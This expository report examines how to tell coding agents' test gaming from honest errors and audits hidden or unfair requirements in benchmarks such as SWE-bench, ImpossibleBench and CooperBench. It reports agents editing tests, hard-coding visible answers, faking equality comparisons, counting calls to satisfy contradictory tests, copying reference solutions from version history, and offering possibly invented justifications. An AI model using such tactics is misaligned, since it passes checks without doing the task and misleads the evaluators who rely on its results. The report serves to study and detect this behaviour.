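In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid having to explain failures by using passes as the evidence. They make the visible tests contradict the task text, so a program that passes the tests must violate the text. In the main experiments, they instruct the agent to stop and report any such contradiction instead of writing code to work around it, so an agent that follows the instructions scores zero.

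The researchers used a language model to alter existing tasks in two ways. In the *one-off* variant, the model changes the expected result of a single test, for example from 2 to 3. In the *conflicting* variant, it adds a second copy of a test with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other. Each variant contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off variant and 54% of the conflicting variant. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others recognized the test input and returned the answer it required. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compares as equal to any string. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had its program count how often the tests called a function so that the same input could produce two different results,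 which is hard to explain as an ordinary error.

The rates depend strongly on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when agents could stop and ask for human help. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

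In the one-off variant, a pass is gaming only if the text rules out the altered result. To check the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded those in which the original developers' code, or a submission with no changes, still passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

This check shows that the altered result differs from the reference solution's, but the text may permit both. Suppose someone altered the "1.5h" test to expect an error instead of 5400. The reference solution would fail the test, so the task would pass the check. But the careful parser would pass the test without cheating. The conflicting variant avoids this problem because no program can return two results for the same input unless it keeps track of its calls or tampers with the comparison.

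Zhong and colleagues found a few passes even when the agents could not see the tests. They attribute most of these to programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. An agent can hardly have gamed a test it never saw, so chance or the program's design is a better explanation for these passes than gaming.

An agent's intent can be unclear even when its code plainly contradicts the instructions. One task asked for a fix so that Django, a web framework, would stop using an outdated option name. The altered test required the code to use the outdated name when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

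ImpossibleBench measures what an agent does when it cannot pass by legitimate means, which is narrower than gaming in general. Gabor and colleagues point out that most of their own problems are solvable, and that a user may want a mistaken test corrected unless the instructions forbid it. On ambiguous problems, they found gaming rates of 44% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 0% and 5% on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. They suggest that models may be more willing to store a valid but arbitrary answer than a wrong one, though their figures come from nine problems.

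### Results on current models

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small Python tasks written for the study, each with four tests that agree with the task description and one that contradicts it. For example, the description of the palindrome task says to ignore case and punctuation, but one test requires the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The table shows how often each model gamed the tests.

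| Model | Ghosh, one-off | Ghosh, conflicting | Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | not tested | 65% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 39 of 90 one-off tasks in one study and none of 120 attempts in the other. The studies used different tasks and instructions, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. Ghosh also found that one of the original, supposedly solvable tasks used for comparison already had a visible test that contradicted its description, and some agents had fitted their code to the test.

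Ozer and Nti told the agents to implement each function according to its specification, and told them that the task "is accepted when all tests pass". In a later run with seven models, they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of the 280 attempts in that run involved gaming.

This result affects how to read the high rates in the table. Without the added sentence, the agent had two conflicting demands and no rule for choosing between them. A pass might mean that the agent gave the tests more weight than the text, which is questionable but not necessarily disobedient. The missing rule has the same effect as a hidden requirement, because the evaluator counts one of two defensible readings as misconduct. However, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek identified the conflict in their written reasoning in 95% of cases, so the agents were not simply confused.

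Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect in a less ambiguous setting, where the instructions explicitly forbade code written to pass the faulty test. A GPT-5.6 model working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. When Vaid told it that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, it broke the rule in 30 of 68 attempts (44%). Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every experiment that included it.

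### Other ways to tell gaming from error

Reading the code is the most direct way to tell these failures apart. The lookup table contains the visible inputs but no rule, while the hasty parser contains an incorrect rule. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. They had a model read each program together with its tests and count it as gaming only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values designed to pass them. The model's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

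Detecting gaming is harder in large programs. Zhong and colleagues tested model judges on passes from their impossible tasks, and the judges caught 86–89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents had internet access and instructions not to cheat, nine model judges disagreed on 40–57% of the three stronger models' tasks.

A record of the agent's actions can help, but the same action may be gaming in one task and ordinary work in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) flags agents that search the system's installed packages, but in a task about a broken build system, the researchers concluded that this search was part of the repair.

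Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, therefore call a pass a violation only if the record shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. A pass without this evidence may still be "unearned", for instance because the grader was too weak. When two of the coauthors independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, they agreed on 31, and the same person was stricter on the other eight.

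Their audit also found gaming that evaluators would miss if they looked only for programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, many agents found the reference solution in the project's version history. If the hidden tests check a requirement that came from that solution but isn't in the task description, a copy of the solution passes, while a careful program written from the description alone fails. An evaluator who looked for gaming among the failures would then suspect the careful program and overlook the copy.

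Evaluators can also design tasks to reveal shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds deliberate weaknesses to 89 tasks, and the environment automatically detects when an agent exploits one. A detection shows that the agent took a particular shortcut, whether or not its program also contains errors.

A simpler option is to include some hidden tests that closely resemble the visible ones. The input "3h" differs from the visible "2h" only in its number. The lookup table crashes on it, while the hasty parser returns the right answer. Suppose that, with such tests, only 5% of the programs with ordinary errors in the invented example pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one, while 90% of gamed programs still do. If the tests are fair, a program with this pattern is then gamed with probability 90/105, or about 0.86. These tests reveal little about harder cases such as "2h5s", so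 an evaluator who wants to measure both gaming and correctness needs to score them separately from the harder tests.

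## How often benchmarks test what they never asked for

Several groups have audited existing benchmarks task by task for hidden requirements and other defects. They found defects in anywhere from about one task in seven to more than half. The figures vary because the auditors examined different tasks, read different material, and defined defects differently.

### OpenAI's three audits

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its text was underspecified and whether its tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, 68.3% were removed for these or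 other reasons. OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict.

OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

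The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified did not remove every defective task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests enforced particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model failed them, so the 59.4% rate is weak evidence about the other 362. Still, at least about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were defective.

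One of the 138 tasks is to make a tool for drawing class diagrams read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task text never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with a function called `nthroot_mod`. The task text includes only one of these issues, and models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

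A model can also meet a hidden requirement from memory. In one Django task, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Tests like these favour models trained on the project's later history.

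OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks, also taken from project histories. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two further reviews, based on the instructions, tests and models' past attempts. In one review, Codex-based agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task, each forming a view from the text, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share at about 30%.

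OpenAI sorts the defects into four categories, which the notation S(x) for the permitted results and A(x) for the accepted ones makes more precise:

| Category | Relation between S(x) and A(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The grader rejects permitted results over a detail of implementation | The name `get_annotation` |
| Underspecified prompt | The grader rejects permitted results because they lack behaviour that the text omits | The two extra `nthroot_mod` issues |
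| Misleading prompt | The text points to results that the grader rejects | One leading space in the text, two in the tests |
| Low-coverage test | The grader accepts results that the text rules out, or never tries the input | "2h5s" graded as "any positive number" |

The example with the spaces comes from a SWE-Bench Pro task about writing out entries in a table of contents. The task description specifies the format down to single characters, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, which makes them faulty in this report's terms, because a program that follows the description exactly fails by one character.

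### Tests that check too little

Low coverage is the only one of the four defects that raises scores, because it lets wrong programs pass. It also accounts for most of the disagreement between OpenAI's two reviews. It was the engineers' most common label in 9.4% of the 731 tasks (about 69), against 4.1% (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. If each broken task counts once, under its main problem, the other three defects make 180 tasks (25% of the benchmark) unfair to a correct program by the engineers' count and 170 (23%) by the agents'. The reviews agreed less on individual tasks than these totals suggest, since the engineers' labels matched the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

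The best models had passed 80.3% of the same 731 tasks, or about 587. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agent-assisted count and 482 by the engineers'. Models must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second, and low coverage can explain at most 30 or 69 of those, respectively. The rest have a hidden requirement or a contradiction that a model got past anyway, so unfair tasks don't simply subtract a fixed amount from every system's score. Models may have passed these tasks through lucky guesses, memory, or the reference solutions that agents could find in the version history of the benchmark's first release.

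*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in less common programming languages, repaired one test that was too strict and another that was too lenient. The first correctly checked that the program accepted a description in one text format, but it also required the program to convert descriptions from a second format into the first. *Longtail-SWE* removed this extra requirement, and three patches by Claude Opus then passed. The second test checked five types of protocol error but not a further group that the task text explicitly covered, so it accepted an incomplete patch. The repaired test rejects that patch.

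One wrong program that passes a test proves the test is too weak, but to prove a test is too strict, someone has to judge whether the specification allows the programs it rejects.

### CooperBench and the effect of exclusion

CooperBench, the benchmark of paired features, scores 652 pairs, and a pair passes only if the program passes the tests for both features. Du and colleagues audited it while evaluating Relic, their system for organising teams of agents. They list 38 problems, which together affect 183 pairs, or 28%. The same feature appears in many pairs, so one bad sentence in its specification can affect many of them.

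One task text, for example, requires error handling, but the tests accept only the exact message "Editing failed", which the text never gives. This affects 11 pairs. The mismatch between `compress` and `compression` affects nine. Another nine are affected by a task whose text allows a colon or a hyphen as a separator but doesn't specify whether one value may use both, and the tests reject values that do. Two features for saving image files contradict each other. One requires the program to preserve a file's read-only state when it saves to a different file, while the other requires the same default operation to make the destination writable. No program can satisfy both texts, so S(x) is empty.

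Du and colleagues call a problem a definite defect if they can establish it directly from the task text and the tests, as with "Editing failed". They call it an ambiguity if several behaviours fit the text but the tests accept only one, as with the separators. There are 21 definite defects affecting 111 pairs and 12 ambiguities affecting 71, with seven pairs in both groups. The remaining five problems, which they did not grade, add eight pairs. The tests are unfair in both cases, but ambiguities are more open to dispute because they depend on what a reader may infer, which the next section discusses.

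The researchers then recomputed the scores without the affected pairs. The table compares Relic with Team, the strongest of three systems with published results on CooperBench, on pairs where Relic had an official verdict.

| Pairs kept | Relic | Team | Relic's lead in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (616) | 388 (63.0%) | 391 (63.5%) | −3 |
| Without definite defects (535) | 383 (71.6%) | 378 (70.7%) | 5 |
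| Without any listed problem (469) | 371 (79.1%) | 349 (74.4%) | 22 |

Of the 147 pairs excluded between the first row and the last, Relic had passed 17 and Team had passed 42. Both scores rise because both systems had failed most of these pairs, and the order changes because Relic had failed more of them. The exclusions shift the difference between the systems by 25 passes in Relic's favor, of which 8 come from definite defects and 17 from ambiguities and ungraded problems. Most of Relic's lead therefore depends on the more debatable exclusions.

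The auditors' own system gained, and they ran the audit alongside that system's runs. Such an audit can produce a lead without any dishonesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally good systems each pass 480 of 800 sound tasks and guess right on 60 of 200 unfair ones, so that both score 54%. The developers of one system study its failures, find that 140 of them are on unfair tasks, and exclude those tasks. Their system keeps all 540 passes and now scores 540/860, or 63%. If the other system's correct guesses are independent of the first's, it loses about 42 passes and scores 498/860, or 58%. The first system now leads an equally good one by five points because its developers looked for unfair tests only among the tasks it had failed.

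Du and colleagues took precautions that limit this effect. Once they had confirmed a problem, they excluded every pair it affected, including pairs that Relic had passed. They applied the same exclusions to every system, kept the original outcomes, reported scores under all three policies, and published the full list of problems so others can dispute any entry. Some risk remains, because Relic's failures could still have influenced which problems they investigated.

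The records are also slightly inconsistent, as a separate tally of the excluded pairs gives Relic 21 passes but the scores imply 17. Even with four fewer passes in the last row, Relic would stay ahead of Team. The difference in models is a bigger reason for caution. Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Team on GPT-5.5, so the gap between their scores could reflect the model as well as how the agents were organised. The researchers also compared systems that all used Claude Opus 4.6 on a fixed set of 48 pairs. The audit removed one pair, which only Relic had passed. Of the remaining 47, Relic passed 28 and a single agent working alone passed 26.

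### Detecting unfair tests automatically

Expert review is expensive to repeat for every new benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, have language models do it instead. The models consider competent developers who know the project and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix that such developers might write pass the tests? The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

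1. The tests check the behaviour that the specification describes, almost word for word.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. The tests check visible behaviour but insist on one valid choice among several, such as an exact message.
4. The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for instance by calling a private function.

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task using only its specification and tests. The lower score counts, so the panel flags a task only if both models give it at least 3.

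Aggarwal and Hu checked the panel against tasks already known to be fair or unfair. The unfair tasks were those where all three of OpenAI's annotators in 2024 had said that the tests might reject valid solutions, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose overly narrow tests other researchers had repaired. The fair tasks were Verified tasks that none of the three annotators had objected to and that at least 90% of the top 30 systems had solved, with differing code. On 206 tasks not used to develop the prompt, the panel flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. It caught 97% of the unfair tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer specifications that include more of the details the tests check.

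Across the whole benchmarks, the panel flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). If the error rates above held for all of Verified, the true share r would satisfy 0.89r + 0.04(1 − r) = 0.234, which again gives about 23%. They probably don't hold, because the tasks used to measure them were clear cases, and the two models agreed much better on those (κ = 0.82) than on the full benchmarks (0.61 and 0.62). Pro had no known fair tasks, so the panel's false alarm rate there is unknown.

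A more direct check is to loosen the tests and regrade failed submissions. For each flagged Verified task, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove only the requirements that the specification leaves open. The new tests still had to fail the unrepaired code, pass the reference solution, and pass the solutions that had passed before. When Aggarwal and Hu used them to regrade 2,186 failed submissions from the top 30 systems, 61% of the submissions passed. In one task, the goal is to make a login form show its maximum length again. The original test requires the integer 255, so it rejects a fix that stores the text "255", although both produce the same web page.

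Weaker tests let more programs through, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the submissions that had failed those tests, 29% passed the loosened versions. Five tasks accounted for most of these passes. In four of them, the submissions that the researchers inspected had missed a related case that the removed check covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. When Aggarwal and Hu withheld the judges' findings and allowed the model to leave tests alone, it left all the unflagged ones unchanged, and 49% of the submissions on flagged tasks still passed. This comparison is less independent than it looks, because the model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges.

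If every changed verdict were a true correction, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. That is an upper limit. One task is to make the code checker pylint store its data according to a published convention, and the issue names a folder. The test requires a different folder, and none of the 30 systems passed it. All 30 pass the loosened test, but so would a program that wrote to a temporary folder, which the issue does not support. Errors in the other direction, where tests accept wrong solutions, are of comparable size. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS project, whose additional tests rejected about 20% of the submissions from the top 30 systems that Verified's original tests had accepted.

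### Why reviewers of the same benchmark disagree

Wang, Xu and He (2026, *PAIChecker*) read all 500 Verified tasks and the discussions around each issue and pull request. They found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 68 tasks (13.6%). This is well below the panel's 117, but the two counts measure different things.

The largest group in the count by Wang and colleagues is 30 tasks whose pull requests were faulty or incomplete and needed a later correction. The tests from such a pull request may treat a bug as correct. One can discover this from the project's later history, which Aggarwal and Hu's panel never sees. Wang and colleagues also count three tasks whose pull request completed an earlier one, because the agent benefits from work already in the code. That may distort a score, but it doesn't hide any requirement from the agent.

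The panel, however, found more tasks whose tests depend on unstated details. It gave 78 tasks a score of 3, the level for tests that accept only one of several valid choices, while Wang and colleagues found just one task whose tests require exact wording absent from the issue. Wang and colleagues call an issue incomplete only if a maintainer asked for missing information or later discussion changed the request. This standard is more objective than a reader's impression, but it misses the common case in which a maintainer understands a bug report and would accept several different fixes, only one of which passes the tests.

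The panel can also miss things, because it cannot see the project's code, where an agent might find a convention that settles the detail. OpenAI's investigating agents could check for such conventions, but they and the engineers examined only the 286 Pro tasks the filter selected, so any defects in the other 445 went uncounted. The panel read all 731, which may partly explain why it flagged more.

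These choices affect how much an audit changes a leaderboard. Excluding the 68 mismatched tasks raised scores by 2.8 percentage points on average and changed the rank of 84 of 131 systems, mostly by one or two places.

### When every agent fails the same task

Both studies of Verified found defects concentrated among unsolved tasks. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch in 14 of the 34 tasks (41%) that none of the 131 systems had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. The panel flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved.

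Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, uses this pattern to find defects. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of problem in electric power engineering. An agent submits a structured solution, and a program recomputes the physical quantities and checks them against the constraints. Trashchenkov treats varied failures on a task as evidence about the agents, but first suspects the task when all the agents fail in the same way. To test that suspicion, Trashchenkov corrects the specification and runs the agents again. This exposed unstated conventions, misdescribed fields and overly strict comparisons, and in each case the agents recovered after the text was corrected.

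The method also exposed a mistake in the grader. On a task that involved locating a fault in a network, all three agents named the same section, which fitted the instrument readings and the customers' complaints. The grader's answer was a different section because its model of the instruments had an off-by-one error. The benchmark's reference solver used the same function as the grader, so their answers matched and the usual self-check passed. On another task, about scheduling energy storage, however, the specification was sound and every agent had made the same mistake.

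A unanimous failure is stronger evidence of a defective task when good agents rarely fail. If three agents each fail 5% of sound tasks independently, the probability that all three fail a given task is 0.05³, so we would expect about 0.005 such cases in 41 tasks. If each agent fails half of the tasks, all three will fail about five of the 41 even when no task is defective. Real agents share weaknesses, so the true numbers are higher, although counting only the tasks that agents fail in the same way removes some of these cases. Trashchenkov accepts that unanimous failure becomes weaker evidence as tasks get harder, and recommends independently recomputing the answers to unsolved tasks. The method also misses any hidden requirement that one of the agents happens to guess.

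## How complete a specification has to be

Auditors of the same benchmark reach different counts partly because they disagree about what a reader can infer from a task text. Authors can't settle this by stating every requirement. The text of `parse_duration`, for example, doesn't say that the function must leave the user's files alone, and nobody would want it to.

An evaluator can therefore judge completeness only against a particular set of tests. A specification is complete enough if it rules out every result that the grader rejects, which is the definition of a fair test applied to the whole suite. It can leave anything else undecided.

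This standard is very demanding if the grader accepts only what matches one reference solution. Gorinova and colleagues argue that such grading is fair only when the task effectively forces the agent to make every decision reflected in that solution. Real tasks are rarely specified that tightly, since developers also ask agents to design an interface or choose between architectures. Gorinova and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers who keep a single reference solution state which behaviours are required and which are incidental.

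### Explicit, implied and open requirements

An *explicit* requirement is one that the specification states. An *implied* requirement is one that a competent reader would infer from convention, the surrounding code or the program's purpose. Everything else is *open*, and a program may settle it either way. An evaluator may test implied requirements because they are not hidden. A hidden requirement is one that the specification neither states nor implies.

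| Behaviour of `parse_duration` | Class |
|---|---|
| "2h5s" gives 7205 | explicit |
| The function never runs its input as Python code | implied |
| "1.5h" does not give 18,000 | implied |
| "1.5h" gives either 5400 or an error | open |
| An empty string gives either 0 or an error | open |
| The type of exception for "banana" | depends on the surrounding code |

The second row needs explaining. A programmer can write a short parser by turning "1h30m" into the sum `1*3600 + 30*60` and passing it to Python's `eval`, which executes text as code. This gives the right answer for every valid duration, but it lets anyone who controls the input run commands on the machine. A disguised command is not a duration, so the specification doesn't define what the function should return for it. A competent programmer would still know that the function must not execute it.

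The empty string is an open case because it could defensibly be given a total of 0 or rejected as invalid. It doesn't break the rule that each unit may appear "at most once", so its total could be 0. But text without any numbers is hardly a duration, which is a reason to reject it.

The surrounding code can change which class a requirement belongs to, as with the type of exception a function raises. Python programmers conventionally raise `ValueError` when an argument has the right type but an unsuitable value. That convention alone is a weak reason to fail a program that raises an exception of its own. But if the function belongs to a project whose other parsers all raise `ValueError`, and the code that calls them catches only that, the requirement is implied. The wording of the error message is open in both cases.

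What a specification implies also depends on who reads it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TESTJACK* that people who write specifications routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer, which does no harm as long as writer and reader share the same background. A specification is under-specified if its writer requires unstated behaviour that the reader cannot infer.

### Counting the models that skip a requirement

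Nobody can observe Iᵣ directly, so Yao and colleagues estimate it from what models do. Their system, TestJack, looks for mistakes in submissions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An agent writes new tests for requirements that a submission may violate, and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. A second agent removes tests that check for anything the task text doesn't require. On five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%).

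If the agent can quote a clause that states the requirement a new test checks, every program that fails the test is wrong, however many fail. Some of the new tests check behaviour that the text doesn't state, and for these the researchers count how many models skip the requirement. A model *skips* a requirement if most of its passing submissions on that task fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip it, the researchers class the requirement as ambiguous and reject no submission because of it. If half or fewer skip it, they class it as implied. They count models rather than submissions so that a model with many runs can't dominate the result.

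By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, have an ambiguous requirement. DeepSWE's own tests don't check the ambiguous behaviour, so this defect differs from the ones that audits found in SWE-bench. The tasks would have become unfair only if someone had added the new tests.

In one of them, the agent adds a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log window. New entries should scroll the view only when the window is "already following the end", but the text doesn't define the flag. It could mean only that the view is at the end, or also that automatic scrolling is on. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution uses the second meaning, but all 30 submissions that the researchers audited use the first. In another task, a monitoring program announces that a server has recovered after two successful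 checks in a row. The reference solution resets its counter before the announcement and reports 0, while all seven audited submissions report 2. Yao and colleagues say that one extra sentence and an example would resolve each ambiguity.

In both cases, a reader can find two sensible readings in the text without counting how many models skip the requirement. The count matters more when the text is clear but models still don't follow it. Suppose four of six models write `parse_duration` with `eval`. No clause forbids this, and more than half of the models skip the requirement to avoid it, so the rule classes the requirement as ambiguous. But the models may be able to recognize that running untrusted text is dangerous.

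The researchers raise this objection themselves: "Skipping is not the same as ambiguity". They note that training rewards based on tests give a model no credit for behaviour that no test checks, and that the software around an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how such neglect can happen. An agent considers a choice that meets the requirement but commits to one that doesn't, accepting it as good enough. In one example, the task required the agent's program to apply new data only to fields that had failed. The agent considered doing so, but chose an approach that broke the requirement in order to preserve an error, which the task did not require.

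The rule can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ambiguous requirement as clear. Suppose a text supports two readings equally well, and six models choose between them independently with equal probability. The rule classifies the requirement as ambiguous only if at least four models choose the reading that the reference solution doesn't use, which happens with probability 22/64, or 0.34. In the other 66% of cases, it treats the reference solution's reading as implied and rejects correct programs that follow the other one. (The second agent should discard many such tests first, and real models don't choose independently.) This mistake is more serious for a fair evaluation than classifying a clear requirement as ambiguous, which only lets some careless programs through.

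The count is therefore a good way to find sentences that need a second look, but it can't show whether the text implies a requirement. It would help to ask the models what the text requires, as well as watching what they build. *SWE-Clar* (2026) measures these separately in a benchmark where the agent starts from an incomplete request and can question a simulated client. One check tests whether the agent has understood a requirement, and separate acceptance tests check whether the software meets it. An agent that passes the first check and fails the second has either neglected a requirement it understood or made an ordinary error.

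### Agreement as evidence of determinacy

A more ambitious approach is to measure how much of a program's behavior a specification determines. A specification *determines* a decision if all conforming programs handle it the same way. Formally, M(d) = M′(d) for every pair of conforming programs M and M′, where M(d) is how program M handles decision d. The specification's *determinacy* is the share of relevant decisions that it determines. In the earlier notation, the specification determines the result for an input x when S(x) has exactly one member.

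Fairness doesn't require full determinacy, because a test on the empty string can accept both 0 and an error.

Researchers can't inspect every program that conforms to a specification, so they check whether a few agree. If two conforming programs differ, that proves the specification left the decision open, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the specification settles it, because the next program might differ.

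Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show that agreement among programs can be misleading when they all come from one model. One task in MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, other numbers and text. Every time they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the task, it wrote a program that returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. The model's consistency gave no sign that the task description could be read another way.

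They found that models settled on a single wrong behaviour in over 10% of MBPP tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. On versions of MBPP made deliberately vague or contradictory, the rate rose to over 50%. Some of the LiveCodeBench cases may be ordinary errors that a model makes every time on a hard problem, since the measure counts any behaviour that is consistent and wrong.

Drawing more samples from the model doesn't remove the difficulty. By the earlier calculation for randomly drawn tests, 29 independent samples that all behave alike give 95% confidence that at most 10% of further samples would differ. But this bound covers only the model's own output, not the programs another programmer could reasonably write from the same text.

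#### The EPAM study

In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), of the software company EPAM Systems, tried to measure determinacy with several models at once. They wrote an 18-document specification for moving code from the Oracle database system to another, PostgreSQL. They had the same panel of models translate the same 75 pieces of code with and without the specification, because a change of model could otherwise look like an effect of the text. They then loaded each translation into a fresh PostgreSQL database and compared the decisions the models had made.

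| Panel | Measure | No specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Loads without error | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Two models | Agreement | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Three models | Loads without error | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Three models | Agreement | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The specification clearly helped the models write code that loads, but it had no measurable effect on how often they agreed. When the researchers repeated identical runs on 25 of the pieces, the difference between the two conditions varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points. They estimate that it would vary by roughly 8 points for all 75 pieces, so a rise of 0.7 points and a fall of 3.5 are both well within the variation between identical runs.

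Agreement barely changed because the models already agreed 83% of the time in the control, where they had no specification. They did so because they shared the usual habits of people who do such migrations. For error codes, they agreed in every case with or without the specification. In an earlier run, the researchers had found 97% agreement on error codes and credited it to the specification. They later found that a set-up mistake had withheld the relevant documents, so the models had never seen the rule.

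Models can also agree because they both break a rule. After one revision of the specification, the two models differed less often, and the researchers recorded the revision as a success. But compliance with the rule had fallen from 57% to 50% for one model and from 20% to 3% for the other.

The same control would be useful for `parse_duration`. Suppose nine out of ten models, given the specification, write code that returns an error for "1.5h". If nine out of ten also do so given only the function's name and one example, then the sentence about units had no measurable effect. The models probably just tend to parse whole numbers, and their agreement isn't good evidence that the text rules out fractions.

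Stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Grynets and colleagues placed one rule, word for word, in different parts of a document. Models complied 19% of the time when the rule was absent, 23% when it was in a closing paragraph, 42% when it was in the main decision table, and 34% when it was in both places. Nearly all of the effect came from one model. An agent that overlooks a rule in a closing paragraph has still made an ordinary error, but a benchmark with buried requirements measures careful reading as well as programming.

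The study covers one specification, written for a fictional company, and models that share strong tendencies. The same specification might increase agreement noticeably among weaker or more varied models. More successful loading also did not mean more correct data. In a separate comparison with a running Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks matched both with and without the specification.

### The case for leaving requirements unstated

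So far the remedy for a hidden requirement has been to write it down or to accept more results. Some benchmark designers object that this removes something worth measuring. For example, a task might ask an agent to write a minimal clone of Git, the program developers use to record and restore versions of their files. The agent's program might let a user record a file from outside the project's folder, then overwrite that file when the user switches to another version. This is dangerous, but the task text has no rule against it.

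If a specification doesn't forbid a dangerous behavior, an auditor who goes by the text would call a test for it too strict. The evaluator can add a sentence that forbids it, and another for each similar danger, until the task only measures whether the agent can follow a long list of instructions. Employers expect developers to think of such dangers unprompted, so on this view, a benchmark that spells them all out will overstate how useful its best agents would be at work.

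METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has some evidence that unstated requirements matter in practice. In August 2025 it published a comparison of test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. Reviewers examined 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the hidden tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor or missing documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or types. The reviewers estimated that submissions that passed would need another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on each task.

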